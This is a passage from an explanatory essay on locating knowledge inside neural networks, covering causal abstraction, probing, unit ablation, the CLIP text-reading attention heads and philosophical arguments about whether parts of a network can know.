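Researchers can combine such exchanges to test whether a network follows a whole procedure. In this method, called causal abstraction, they write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and propose which activations correspond to which step. They then exchange those activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework in general form.

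For the two-pixel network, the algorithm could be "report an edge if at least one pixel is white and they are not both white". If h corresponds to the step that checks whether both are white, the algorithm predicts the output correctly for all four pictures, whatever value h is given. If k corresponds to that step instead, the algorithm predicts that changing k will change the output in three cases, but the output does not change in any of them.

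Larger networks rarely have a separate unit for each concept. Researchers therefore convert a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, exchange some of those numbers, and convert the result back into activations. They usually allow only linear conversions, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test is uninformative without such a restriction. If any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that each layer's activations still determine the whole input and that some setting of each layer produces each possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough translation can then work out what the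 input was, calculate what the algorithm would output after the exchange, and choose activations that lead the network to that output. The network passes the test because the translation has carried out the algorithm's computation.

The experiments show this can happen in practice, even with networks that can't perform the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the language model must supply the receiver's name. Their algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. It predicted the effects of the exchanges almost perfectly for models with random weights when the translation was flexible. In a model that began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible translation gave nearly perfect scores from the start, while linear translations did so only once the model had finished training.

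The theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists, not that a researcher can find one that works on new cases. The researchers' translation failed when the test sentences contained names they had not used in fitting it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that performance on new cases should play a large part in such tests. They recommend linear translations where there is reason to think the network encodes the concept linearly, and otherwise some compromise between a translation's accuracy and its complexity. They know of no principled way to choose that compromise, and they point out that the earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be was never resolved either.

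A researcher who makes a causal claim about apples therefore has to state which translations were allowed, just as one who reports a figure for V-information has to state the family of predictors. Zeroing h or exchanging its value involves no translation, so Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't undermine that result. The theorem also casts little doubt on Song and colleagues' intervention, which adds a fixed list of numbers at each layer. Lists obtained from drawings of coloured shapes still worked on photographs, which would be surprising if the method itself had supplied the answers.

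## Finding the component

An intervention can show that a network uses a component, but nobody can try every combination of components. ViT-Base has 144 attention heads, and there are 481 million ways to pick five of them. Probes need less computation, since one pass over the photographs provides the activations for testing every layer, but they may pick up information that the network doesn't use. A sensible plan is to use probes to shortlist components and interventions to test them.

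### A procedure in five steps

1. Fix the questions about apples, such as "Is this an apple?", "Does it grow on trees?" and "What colour is it usually?" At least some of them should divide things that belong to the same larger category. Apples grow on trees and strawberries don't, for example, so a component that registers only "fruit" can't give the right answer for both. Whatever the later steps find will apply to these questions only.

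2. Fix the predictor family before seeing any results, because otherwise one could pick the family that favours a preferred component. Nothing in the theory of V-information makes one family the right one. As Hewitt and colleagues note, the reasons have to come from elsewhere, for example from how the network itself reads the component.

3. Measure the usable information at each layer. A rise between two layers shows that the processing between them put the answer into a form this family can read. It doesn't show that the information was missing before, or that any later layer uses it.

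4. Measure what each component adds to the others, by training one probe with it and one without. This can reveal a component that looks useless alone. It doesn't always change the result: when Hewitt and colleagues probed a language model for names and for sentiment, the trend across layers was the same with the baseline as without it.

5. Intervene on the candidates. Run the network on a photograph of an apple, but give one component the activation it has for a pear, then do the reverse. If the label changes, and if the same exchange in randomly chosen components doesn't change it, the network uses that component to tell apples from pears. If nothing changes, the network may still use it, because another component may have taken over.

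The two-pixel network shows how the fourth step can go wrong. Its unit h helps detect an edge, while unit k always has the same value as h but isn't connected to the output. Adding either unit to a logistic predictor that has only the pixels provides one bit about the edge. But once the predictor has one of the units, the other adds nothing. Measuring each unit against all the others would therefore remove both from the shortlist, even though the network uses h. It is safer to try several baselines, keep every component that adds something to at least one of them, and then use the intervention to tell h from k.

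### The usual colour of a grey banana

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Xiaofu Chen, Stella Frank and Yova Kementchedjhieva carried out the first three steps to test whether an encoder's activations contain an object's usual colour. Colour suits this test because one can remove it from a photograph without changing the shapes. A probe that finds "yellow" in the activations for a colour photograph of a banana may only be picking up the colour of the pixels, but a grey photograph has no yellow pixels.

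The researchers added entries from Wikidata, an open database, to Golovanevsky and colleagues' list of objects and their colours. Most of the new entries were Pokémon characters, so they kept only 50 of these characters. That left 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten colours and up to five photographs. White was the most common colour, with 99 kinds, so a probe that always predicted white would be right 14.0 per cent of the time.

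They converted every photograph to greyscale and then spread its brightness values evenly, because brightness can indicate colour. Yellow things, for example, tend to be lighter than purple ones. They ran the photographs through five encoders of similar size, averaged the activations over all patches at each layer, and fitted linear probes to these averages. They tested each colour probe on kinds of object left out of its training, holding out a fifth of the kinds at a time.

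At each encoder's best layer, the probe named the usual colour for 43.8 per cent of objects with DINOv2, 42.4 with SigLIP, 41.5 with CLIP, 40.3 with ViT-MAE and 40.2 with Swin-V2. Scores were 33 to 40 percentage points higher on the original colour photographs. The ten colours, with their actual frequencies, leave 3.29 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate, implies that the probe's guesses from DINOv2 remove at least 0.52 of those bits. A linear probe can therefore recover a modest amount of information about colour from these encoders.

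The greyscale pictures might still contain some trace of the colours they had before conversion. To check this, Chen and colleagues converted both the original pictures and Golovanevsky and colleagues' recoloured versions, such as the blue strawberry, to greyscale. A probe for the object's new colour did little better than always giving the most common answer. Probes for its usual colour did clearly better than that, and about equally well on both versions. What the probes read therefore depends on the kind of object, not on traces of the earlier colour.

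A second set of probes, trained to name the object, improved in roughly the same layers as the colour probes. In the later layers of most encoders, 55 to 65 per cent of the colour probe's answers matched the usual colour of whatever object the other probe had named, whether or not that name was correct. Accuracy on colour also rose with model size, from 41.8 to 48.0 per cent as DINOv2 grew from 22 million to 1.1 billion weights.

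It is less clear how specific the information is. Few flowers are black and many animals are brown, so a probe that had learned only the most common colours of flowers, animals and fruit would beat 14 per cent without detecting anything specific to bananas. Similarly, a probe for "tastes good" may only detect food. The researchers don't regard the link with the object's identity as a flaw, because a usual colour is a property of a kind of object. But the fourth step of the procedure, with the larger category as the baseline, could distinguish information about bananas from information about fruit in general.

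### Following the information to the answer

Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement in three vision-language models, Molmo, mPLUG-Owl and PaliGemma, using only grey pictures. Each model has an encoder, or vision tower, that began as an ordinary CLIP or SigLIP encoder and changed during further training. The table gives the linear probes' highest accuracy at each stage, in per cent, and the models' own answers when asked for the object's typical colour in one word.

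| | Molmo | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual colour, original encoder | 43.9 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| Usual colour, encoder after further training | 36.8 | 30.8 | 42.9 |
| Usual colour, inside the language model | 42.7 | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| Usual colour, the model's own answer | 44.5 | 25.6 | 4.1 |
| Object, original encoder | 65.0 | 64.4 | 73.3 |
| Object, encoder after further training | 26.2 | 7.0 | 71.5 |
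| Object, inside the language model | 59.7 | 57.5 | 69.9 |

In mPLUG-Owl, further training appears to have removed almost all of the encoder's information about objects: probe accuracy fell from 64.4 to 7.0 per cent. But the probes identified objects much better at the output of the next component, the visual interface, a small network that repackages the encoder's output for the language model. Accuracy hardly changed in the language model's first layer and rose a little more in later layers. The researchers probed the interface only for objects, so the colour results show only that accuracy was low in the encoder and higher in the language model.

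When the picture was blank, the probes performed at about chance, so the recovered information came from the picture and must have passed through the encoder in a form that linear probes detect poorly. Averaging may have helped hide it, because the probes used a mean over all patches, while the interface can treat patches differently. Someone who followed the third step and stopped at the encoder would have located the knowledge in the wrong place or concluded that it was gone.

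PaliGemma has the opposite problem. A probe could read the usual colour from its language model for 43.2 per cent of objects, but PaliGemma itself gave the right colour for only 4.1 per cent. Missing information can't fully explain such a low score, because answering "white" every time would have scored 14 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from hundreds of labelled objects and had only ten answers to choose from, while PaliGemma could reply with any word. When asked what colour the object in the picture was, all three models gave the right answer, which was always grey, only 15 to 23 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues think the answers reflect a mix of the picture, the model's associations with the object and its usual ways of phrasing a reply.

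The study included no interventions, so its results don't show whether PaliGemma uses the colour information. To find out, one could change the activations for a grey banana along the direction that the probe reads as "yellow" and see whether any of the model's answers change.

### Single units and spread-out codes

Many researchers looked for concepts in single units before they probed whole layers. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions. Early work mostly tested the first condition.

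The best-known method is network dissection, which is also where Räz's example of an aeroplane unit comes from. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each unit, they marked the places in the photographs where its activation was among its highest 1 per cent. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours appeared. The score for a unit and, say, aeroplanes is

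overlap = (area that both mark) / (area that at least one of them marks)

The researchers named each unit after its best match and listed every match that scored at least 4 per cent. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, they found units for 51 kinds of object. Unit 150 matched aeroplanes with a score of 9.0 per cent.

Freiesleben finds such numbers unimpressive. He points out that even the best examples in the original 2017 work on network dissection reached only about 30 per cent, and that one network had 37 different "aeroplane" units. The scores are not as bad as they look, because a unit that marks 1 per cent of the total area can't score above 20 per cent for a concept that covers 5 per cent of it. Using only a cut-off on unit 150's highest activation, Bau and colleagues could also tell ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy,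 where guessing would give 50. But Freiesleben's objection that many units share one concept still stands.

To test the second condition, Bau and colleagues set units to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. With every unit intact, it was right about "ski resort" 81.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would again give 50. The four units whose removal did the most damage responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy to 64.0 per cent, and removing the twenty most important units lowered it to 53.5. Accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed, falling from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. When the researchers kept only those twenty units and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts 77.7 per cent of the time, although it could no longer identify most other scenes.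 The same tests gave similar results when averaged over all 365 scenes.

This is close to the test that Davies's causal systematicity would require for apples, in which disabling one mechanism should remove the label "apple" without affecting "pear". The mechanism for "ski resort" consists of about twenty units in one layer, and the most important ones respond to simpler things that also occur in other scenes. If a network recognised apples in this way, it might have units for stalks, glossy skin and leaves but no apple unit before its final step.

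Two years earlier, a study had cast doubt on the importance of units that respond to one category. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's selectivity:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and r is its average activation for all the others. A unit with an average of 3 for apples and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only for apples scores 1. The researchers then zeroed units one at a time in three image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to how much damage zeroing it did (a correlation of 0.095). In a network for CIFAR-10, zeroing more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. Replacing selectivity with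 mutual information, which also counts information about several categories, made little difference. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them could mislead people about how it works.

Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) responded with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that selective units matter little for accuracy averaged over all categories, but found that removing one can sharply reduce accuracy in particular categories. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a scene-classification network, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 categories, a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by just 0.06. Removing a unit for waterfalls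 lowered accuracy on the category "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy in some category by over 10 points. The largest of 365 losses will be fairly big partly by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why accuracy fell most in categories where beds or waterfalls matter.

Zhou and colleagues also found that selectivity does predict a unit's largest effect on any single category. Someone looking for the component that handles apples should therefore measure the damage to accuracy on apples, not to overall accuracy.

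*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a later study, which allowed for duplicates by removing several units together, found selectivity mildly useful. Removing units after training also doesn't show whether the network needed to develop such units at all, because it learned with them in place. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by encouraging or discouraging selectivity during training. Freiesleben reports that discouraging it could improve accuracy, while encouraging it reduced accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units matter for learning in the first rounds of training. A unit that responds only to apples may therefore have helped the network learn about apples without being essential later.

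### The attention heads that read writing

Later work on CLIP applied most of the procedure to one ability, reading text in a picture, which had led CLIP to misclassify the apple labelled "iPod". In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues printed wrong names on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word stayed low in the first half and then rose sharply. Attention steps raised both scores and MLPs tended to lower them, so the researchers took attention heads as their candidates.

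To rank the heads, they added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated the share of each head's attention to the picture that went to the patches containing the text. A few heads in ViT-B, the smallest of the models, stood out. All of them were in the second half of the network, just before the sharp rise in the word probe's accuracy. The highest-scoring head also attended more to those patches in some ordinary photographs than in others, and many of these photographs contained watermarks or copyright tags, the sort of text that had misled the horse classifier.

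The researchers went down the ranking and zeroed what each head adds to the class token. They kept a head off if this raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on normal photographs dropped by a full percentage point. Switching off the selected heads, at most 10.1 per cent of the total, raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading text by up to 22 points. Because the researchers had chosen the heads using photographs with printed text, a fairer test is RTA-100, a separate collection that contains real misleading writing. One of the larger models improved from 54.4 to 71.0 per cent accuracy on it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly changed by less than a point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on types of aircraft. The method also worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, in which printed text had lowered accuracy by up to 22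 per cent.

Hufe and colleagues also varied how much of the selected heads' attention went to the picture and how much went to the class token itself. The more attention the picture received, the more often the printed word determined the label. This is stronger evidence than removal alone, because damage to the network would not normally make the printed word's influence rise and fall with one adjustable number.

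These heads carry information about the writing from the patches to the class token, but the patches still hold that information. Zeroing the heads leaves the patches' activations unchanged, and many vision-language models use those activations directly, so misleading text could still affect those models. Finding a similar handful of heads for apples seems unlikely, because information about the object built up gradually over the layers in the experiment, which suggests that many components contribute to it.

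### Information in the weights

All these measurements are of activations. Knowledge that persists from one image to the next, such as the fact that apples are sweet, would have to be in the weights, which a probe trained on activations can't read directly.

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, measure the information in weights by disturbing them. If small random changes to a weight don't affect how well the network does its task, one could store that weight very roughly, so it contains little information about the task. If slight changes ruin the result, one must store the weight precisely. To turn this into a number, they choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the training data and a distribution Q afterwards, and look for the Q that minimises

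average loss with weights drawn from Q + β × KL(Q‖P)

The KL term is the length of the message needed to describe Q to someone who already has P, and β sets how much extra loss is acceptable for a shorter message. At the best Q, the KL term is the information in the weights. If the disturbances to a single weight are normally distributed, their best width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of how steeply the loss rises. If the loss rises four times as steeply for one weight as for another, the first weight needs twice the precision, which is one more bit.

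Achille and colleagues say that the choice of P and of the family for Q is arbitrary. They are interested in how the total changes as β changes, not in the total for a given β. ImageNet's labels come to about 13 million bits, while ViT-Base has 86 million weights, so a full description of the weights would be far longer than all the labels the network learned from. An earlier definition, in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), was the mutual information between the weights and the training set, which one can limit by adding noise to the weights.

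This information concerns the whole task rather than apples specifically. To find the weights that matter specifically for apples, one would need to compare how sensitive the losses on "apple" and "pear" are to each weight. Using the loss on "apple" alone would also pick out the weights that first turn patches into activations, because every label depends on them.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing weights is a good way to check such a finding. If certain weights hold a fact, changing them should change the fact, so the study compared where facts were located with where edits worked, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. To locate a fact, they used Meng and colleagues' test of corrupting and restoring activations, and restored the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at a time. To edit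 it, they used ROME, the method with which Meng and colleagues had made a model place the Eiffel Tower in another city.

How well an edit worked at a given layer had little relation to how much restoring activations there helped, which was the measure of where a fact is located. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard place for these edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's measured location raised this to 94.8 per cent.

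One reason the effect is so small is that the edits nearly always worked. Average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for a fact's location to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these cases, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and location added at most 3.2 percentage points, so ROME's near-perfect success can't fully explain the small effect.

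Hase and colleagues suggest that each layer adds to the information from earlier layers, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Many layers could then store a fact, although only some do. Restoring activations shows where information passes as the model answers, whereas editing shows where one can change the answer. They tested only short factual sentences in two language models, so the relationship between the two methods' results could be different in vision.

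### Whether information predicts the effect of an intervention

The five-step procedure assumes that the components with the most information are good ones to intervene on. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*. Their interest came from medicine, where surgeons implant electrodes to treat depression or addiction and can't try every site in the brain first. They used artificial networks, where they could compare measurements with actual interventions.

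They define the flow of information about a message M through a unit V as

F(V) = the maximum, over all sets S of other units in the layer, of I(M; V | S)

Taking the maximum over baselines credits two units that carry information only together, such as when one holds a scrambled message and the other holds the key. It would also keep both h and k on the shortlist in the two-pixel network. For a connection between units, the researchers multiply the flow through the unit it comes from by the size of the connection's weight.

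In general, information flow can't guarantee anything about the effects of interventions, and they give two counterexamples. One is a unit like k, which carries information about M but has no effect on the output. The other is a unit that acts as a gate. For example, a network might detect apples only in bright pictures and have one unit that registers brightness. Brightness may carry no information about whether there is an apple, but changing that unit can determine whether information about the apple reaches the output. A shortlist of units chosen for their information about apples would omit the brightness unit.

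Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tasks and removed connections one at a time. One task used artificial data, another was to predict from census data whether a person had a high income, and the third was to sort handwritten digits into two groups. The table shows the correlation between how much information about the correct answer flowed through a connection and how accuracy changed when that connection was removed. Negative numbers mean that accuracy fell more when connections with more information were removed.

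| Task | Hidden layers | First layer of connections measured | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 1 of 3 units | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Income, smaller network | 1 of 3 units | −0.77 | −0.11 |
| Income, larger network | 2 of 3 units | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| Digits | 5 of 6 units | −0.12 | +0.03 |

They also measured the flow of information about an attribute that should not affect the result, such as a person's sex. When they weakened the connections or units that carried a lot of this information and little about the correct answer, the output became less biased and slightly less accurate. In the artificial task, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2. On the income data, weakening randomly chosen units gave a worse trade-off between bias and accuracy.

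Venkatesh and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. That answer is justified for groups of components, since choosing them by information flow worked even in the digit network. For single connections, information flow was a useful predictor in the tiny networks but had almost no predictive value in the deepest one, probably because removing one connection there has little effect. Morcos and colleagues had found the same weak link between mutual information and damage for single units in much larger classifiers. The exact measure also becomes impossible to calculate as layers grow. A layer of six units requires 32 baselines for each unit, but a layer of 768 requires 2 to the power of 767, so anyone who applied the measure to ViT-Base would have to choose a few baselines and might miss the one that matters.

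## Whether a part can know, or only the whole

Suppose that zeroing twenty units in one layer of a classifier stops it from using the label "apple" but doesn't affect its use of "pear". One could say that the twenty units know what apples look like, or that the classifier knows this because of them. In both descriptions the units are a carrier of the knowledge, meaning something the knowing depends on, but the descriptions differ over its bearer, meaning the thing that knows. If a stroke leaves a woman unable to recognise apples, the damaged tissue was a carrier of her knowledge, but most people would say that she, not the tissue, has lost it.

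Interventions identify carriers, the parts of a system that carry its knowledge. Whether a carrier can also be a bearer, the thing that knows, depends on what "know" means. Under Rosenschein's definition, even a single logic gate can know things, while some philosophers hold that only whole people and animals can. The arguments against locating knowledge in a part are mostly about bearers, but one of them would also rule out separate carriers.

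### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers can describe the same computer as voltages in circuits, as bits, or as the symbols a program works on. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed a further level of description above the program. An observer at this level ignores how the machine works and treats it as an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. Newell predicts the agent's behaviour by assuming that if it knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. He calls this the principle of rationality, and defines knowledge as whatever an observer must ascribe to the agent to predict its behaviour from this principle.

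Newell argues that no structure inside an agent can be identified with its knowledge. At the lower levels, the machine always processes physical structures, so one can point to the memory cells that hold a bit or a symbol. But knowledge of the world has no limit that an observer could state in advance. A chess player looking at a position may realise that the queen can take the pawn, that it could still do so if the bishop moved, and so on without end. No finite structure could contain all these truths, so the player has to work them out as needed.

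The point about endless truths applies to a vision-language model, which can answer any number of questions about an apple, but hardly to a classifier that can only return one of 1,000 labels. Newell grants that an agent with finite knowledge is possible, though it would be extraordinarily limited, and such a classifier fits that description.

Newell's argument still allows a part to carry knowledge, even if only the whole system can know. In his account, knowledge corresponds to a data structure inside the machine, together with the processes that extract knowledge from it. When programmers say that a program knows the distributive law, he takes them to mean that a structure in the program holds the law and helped to select the program's action. An ablation tests whether the structure meets the second condition.

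Newell also accepts that engineers usefully describe single components as having knowledge. Hearsay II, a program for understanding speech, had modules called knowledge sources, which covered matters such as syntax and the sounds of the language. Such a description treats a component as a small intelligent agent, so it must eventually be replaced by a description of the component's mechanism. Until then it can be a good approximation, because the component has few goals and simple surroundings.

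Treating the whole system as an agent is only an approximation too. If we ascribe to CLIP the goal of naming the object in a picture and the knowledge that the fruit with the "iPod" note is an apple, we would wrongly predict the label "apple". Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete, and when we can't predict behaviour at that level, we have to look at the processing.

### The aeroplane and its engines

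Neuroscientists often write that the brain knows, believes or decides something. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think such sentences make no sense. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, call the mistake the mereological fallacy, which means describing a part in terms that fit only the whole. For knowledge, their argument runs roughly as follows:

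1. To know something is to have certain abilities, which the knower shows by acting.
2. It makes sense to credit something with these abilities only if its behaviour could show them.
3. Brains and their parts do not behave in ways that could show them.
4. Therefore it makes no sense to say that a brain, or a part of one, knows something.

A toddler who sees the cat run under the sofa and looks for it there shows that she thinks it is there. No part of her brain can go and look, or seem puzzled when the cat has gone. Bennett and Hacker compare this with an aeroplane, which flies although its engines don't. Flying is entirely mechanical, so their point doesn't depend on the mind being non-physical. They allow that some words for sensations apply to parts of the body, since a leg can hurt. They also accept that the brain carries a person's abilities, in the sense that the person would not have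 them without the right neural structures, and they call it the "vehicle" of those abilities.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of their main targets, agrees in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007) that no part of a brain has a belief in the full sense. But he argues that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and believing that it is reasonable to stretch those words to cover them. Just as a young child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor, one of its brain regions can have a partial belief of the same kind, for instance that the doorway in front of her is open. To avoid explaining a mind by putting smaller minds inside it, Dennett requires the parts to become simpler at each step until a mechanism can do their work, as Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*.

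Bennett and Hacker object that Dennett's "sort of believing" explains nothing, because it is unclear what follows from it. They argue that the child sort of believes because she does some of the things a believer does, such as pointing to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, whereas a brain region does none of them.

That complaint is fair when "sort of believes" is left unexplained, but one can often say what the phrase stands for. If someone claims that a unit in a classifier sort of believes there is an apple, a researcher can find out which photographs activate the unit and how the label changes when its activation changes, then state those findings instead of using the word "believes". Balderas Rosas reports that Bennett and Hacker themselves exempt words used in a derived, extended or figurative sense, or with a new meaning. A researcher who defines "this layer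 knows" as "a linear probe can read at least 0.8 bits from this layer" therefore commits no fallacy, as long as no later conclusion relies on the ordinary meaning of "knows".

*The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on the dispute, reports that neuroscientists who know of the criticism do not endorse it. This counts against Bennett and Hacker more than it would against most theorists, because they appeal to the rules people follow when they use words.

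Bennett and Hacker's argument also gives no reason to credit the whole vision system with knowledge rather than its parts. They think it is a mistake to say that a computer remembers or calculates, but a different mistake from saying that a brain does, because a computer is not part of an animal. Anyone they convince will deny that the classifier knows anything. Someone who thinks that labelling photographs is enough to count as knowing can still accept the comparison with the aeroplane, and say that the classifier knows while its ninth layer doesn't. But the ninth layer may still be the right place to look when the classifier stops recognising apples, just as engineers inspect the engines when an aeroplane loses thrust.

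### Sixteen sentences in one network

A more serious problem for finding which part of a network carries its knowledge is that a network can store many facts in the same weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network to classify short sentences about animals as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence was coded as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten true sentences and six false ones, and training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

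Ramsey and colleagues argue that in everyday thinking, beliefs are separate items with separate effects. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the hotel was closed, his belief that the train wasn't running, or both, and there is normally a fact about which beliefs he used. But in the network, many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight helps to encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues find no part that represents a single sentence, and they think it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence played a role in a particular answer. They conclude that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily understand them, but they take no position on whether it does.

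Egan rejects this kind of conclusion in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Quantum physics doesn't support our ordinary view of tables and chairs, but that doesn't show that tables and chairs don't exist. In the same way, a network might know that dogs have fur without having a separate part for this fact. The network as a whole could then have knowledge, but this doesn't identify a part that carries it.

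A better reply is to look for separate causes among the activations. Ramsey and colleagues considered identifying the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of hidden activations that the sentence "Dogs have fur" produces. They rejected this idea because people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas the network has only one pattern at a time. Their objection works for standing knowledge, such as that apples grow on trees, but it doesn't apply to the knowledge that a particular photograph shows an apple, which a classifier needs only while processing that photograph.

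Two facts can also share all their units and still have separate effects. Suppose two units have the activations

u1 = a + r

u2 = a − r

where a is 1 for an apple and 0 for a brick, and r is 1 for a red object and 0 for any other. A red apple gives 2 and 0, a green apple 1 and 1, and a red brick 1 and −1. A later step returns "fruit" if (u1 + u2)/2 is 1. During a run on the red apple, subtracting 1 from both units gives them the values for a red brick, and "fruit" disappears. Subtracting 1 from u1 and adding 1 to u2 gives them the values for a green apple, and "fruit" remains. The network therefore returned "fruit" because the object was an apple and not because it was red, although neither fact has a unit to itself. This is the kind of question about Clouseau that Ramsey and colleagues thought such a network left without an answer.

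Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack the argument at the same point. They give a counterexample to the idea that when the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. Researchers have to test case by case whether one fact can be active without another in a trained vision network, as Song and colleagues did when they changed which shape a question concerned.

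Separate roles are harder to find among the weights, but they are easier to find in Ramsey and colleagues' networks than those researchers suggest. An input of 0 contributes nothing, so the first network uses only 36 of its 68 weights for "Dogs have fur", whose code has eight 1s. Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and held that it made no sense to ask which part of the network encoded the added sentence. The code for that sentence is 11110000 11001000, and its ninth and tenth inputs are 1 for this sentence and 0 for the other sixteen.

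Eight weights lead from those two inputs to the hidden units. One could adjust them so that "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden activations as "Fish have legs", which the network rejects. The network would then reject "Fish have eggs" too, but its other sixteen answers would stay the same, much as Henry forgot only one thing.

This is partly due to how the sentences are encoded. The eight weights are tied to the word "eggs" more than to the sentence, so changing them would also affect "Dogs have eggs". Still, Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden, separate code in such networks would seriously undermine their argument, and they leave it to critics to show that one is likely. The evidence from larger networks is mixed, since the ablations in scene classifiers support the idea of separate parts but Hase and colleagues' edits count against it.

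### Training history

Even when a carrier of knowledge is found, what that knowledge is about may depend on things outside the system. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank customer, Lucie, who can't get a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The arithmetic alone doesn't explain this. With other training material, the same initial network could have learned to estimate people's political views or favourite films. It assesses credit because its developers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases.

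Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist account, on which the content of an AI system's states depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its causal history. They think existing externalist accounts are too specific to humans and need adapting to apply to AI.

Lucie also points to a single unit in the middle of the network, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that only the network as a whole means anything. She is sceptical, and the units for beds and waterfalls in scene classifiers are some evidence for her view.

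### Possible readers

Some commenters on Flint's series argued that whether something counts as knowledge depends on who could read it. Chris Leong wrote that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretive frame, so whether a stored record contains knowledge depends on the frames available in its surroundings. Charlie Steiner explained to Flint why the map on the sinking ship counts as knowledge, and added that anyone trying to work this out from the map's atoms will get some cases wrong without a model of who might read it.

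Flint agreed that knowledge is relative to a goal. But he asked whether there is no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien object inscribed with deep facts about the universe, designed so that any intelligent species could decode it. The two clearly differ, but Leong could say that the difference is in how many possible readers each object has.

Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, wanted to measure the knowledge in an object by how much shorter the description of a fact becomes for someone who already has the object. By this measure, a dot placed on a map at random contains knowledge if it happens to mark the right spot. Thompson welcomed that result because it meant one could assess an inscribed rock without knowing where it came from, but soon noticed that the measure ignores how much computation decoding takes. Someone who judges knowledge by its causal history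 would say that the lucky dot contains none, however many people could read it.

Dependence on a reader is not much of a problem for components inside a network, because the rest of the network reads them. The later weights determine how a component's activations are used, and intervening on the component can reveal that use. Outside readers matter mainly for the final output and for an encoder with no language model attached.

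### Apples and wax copies

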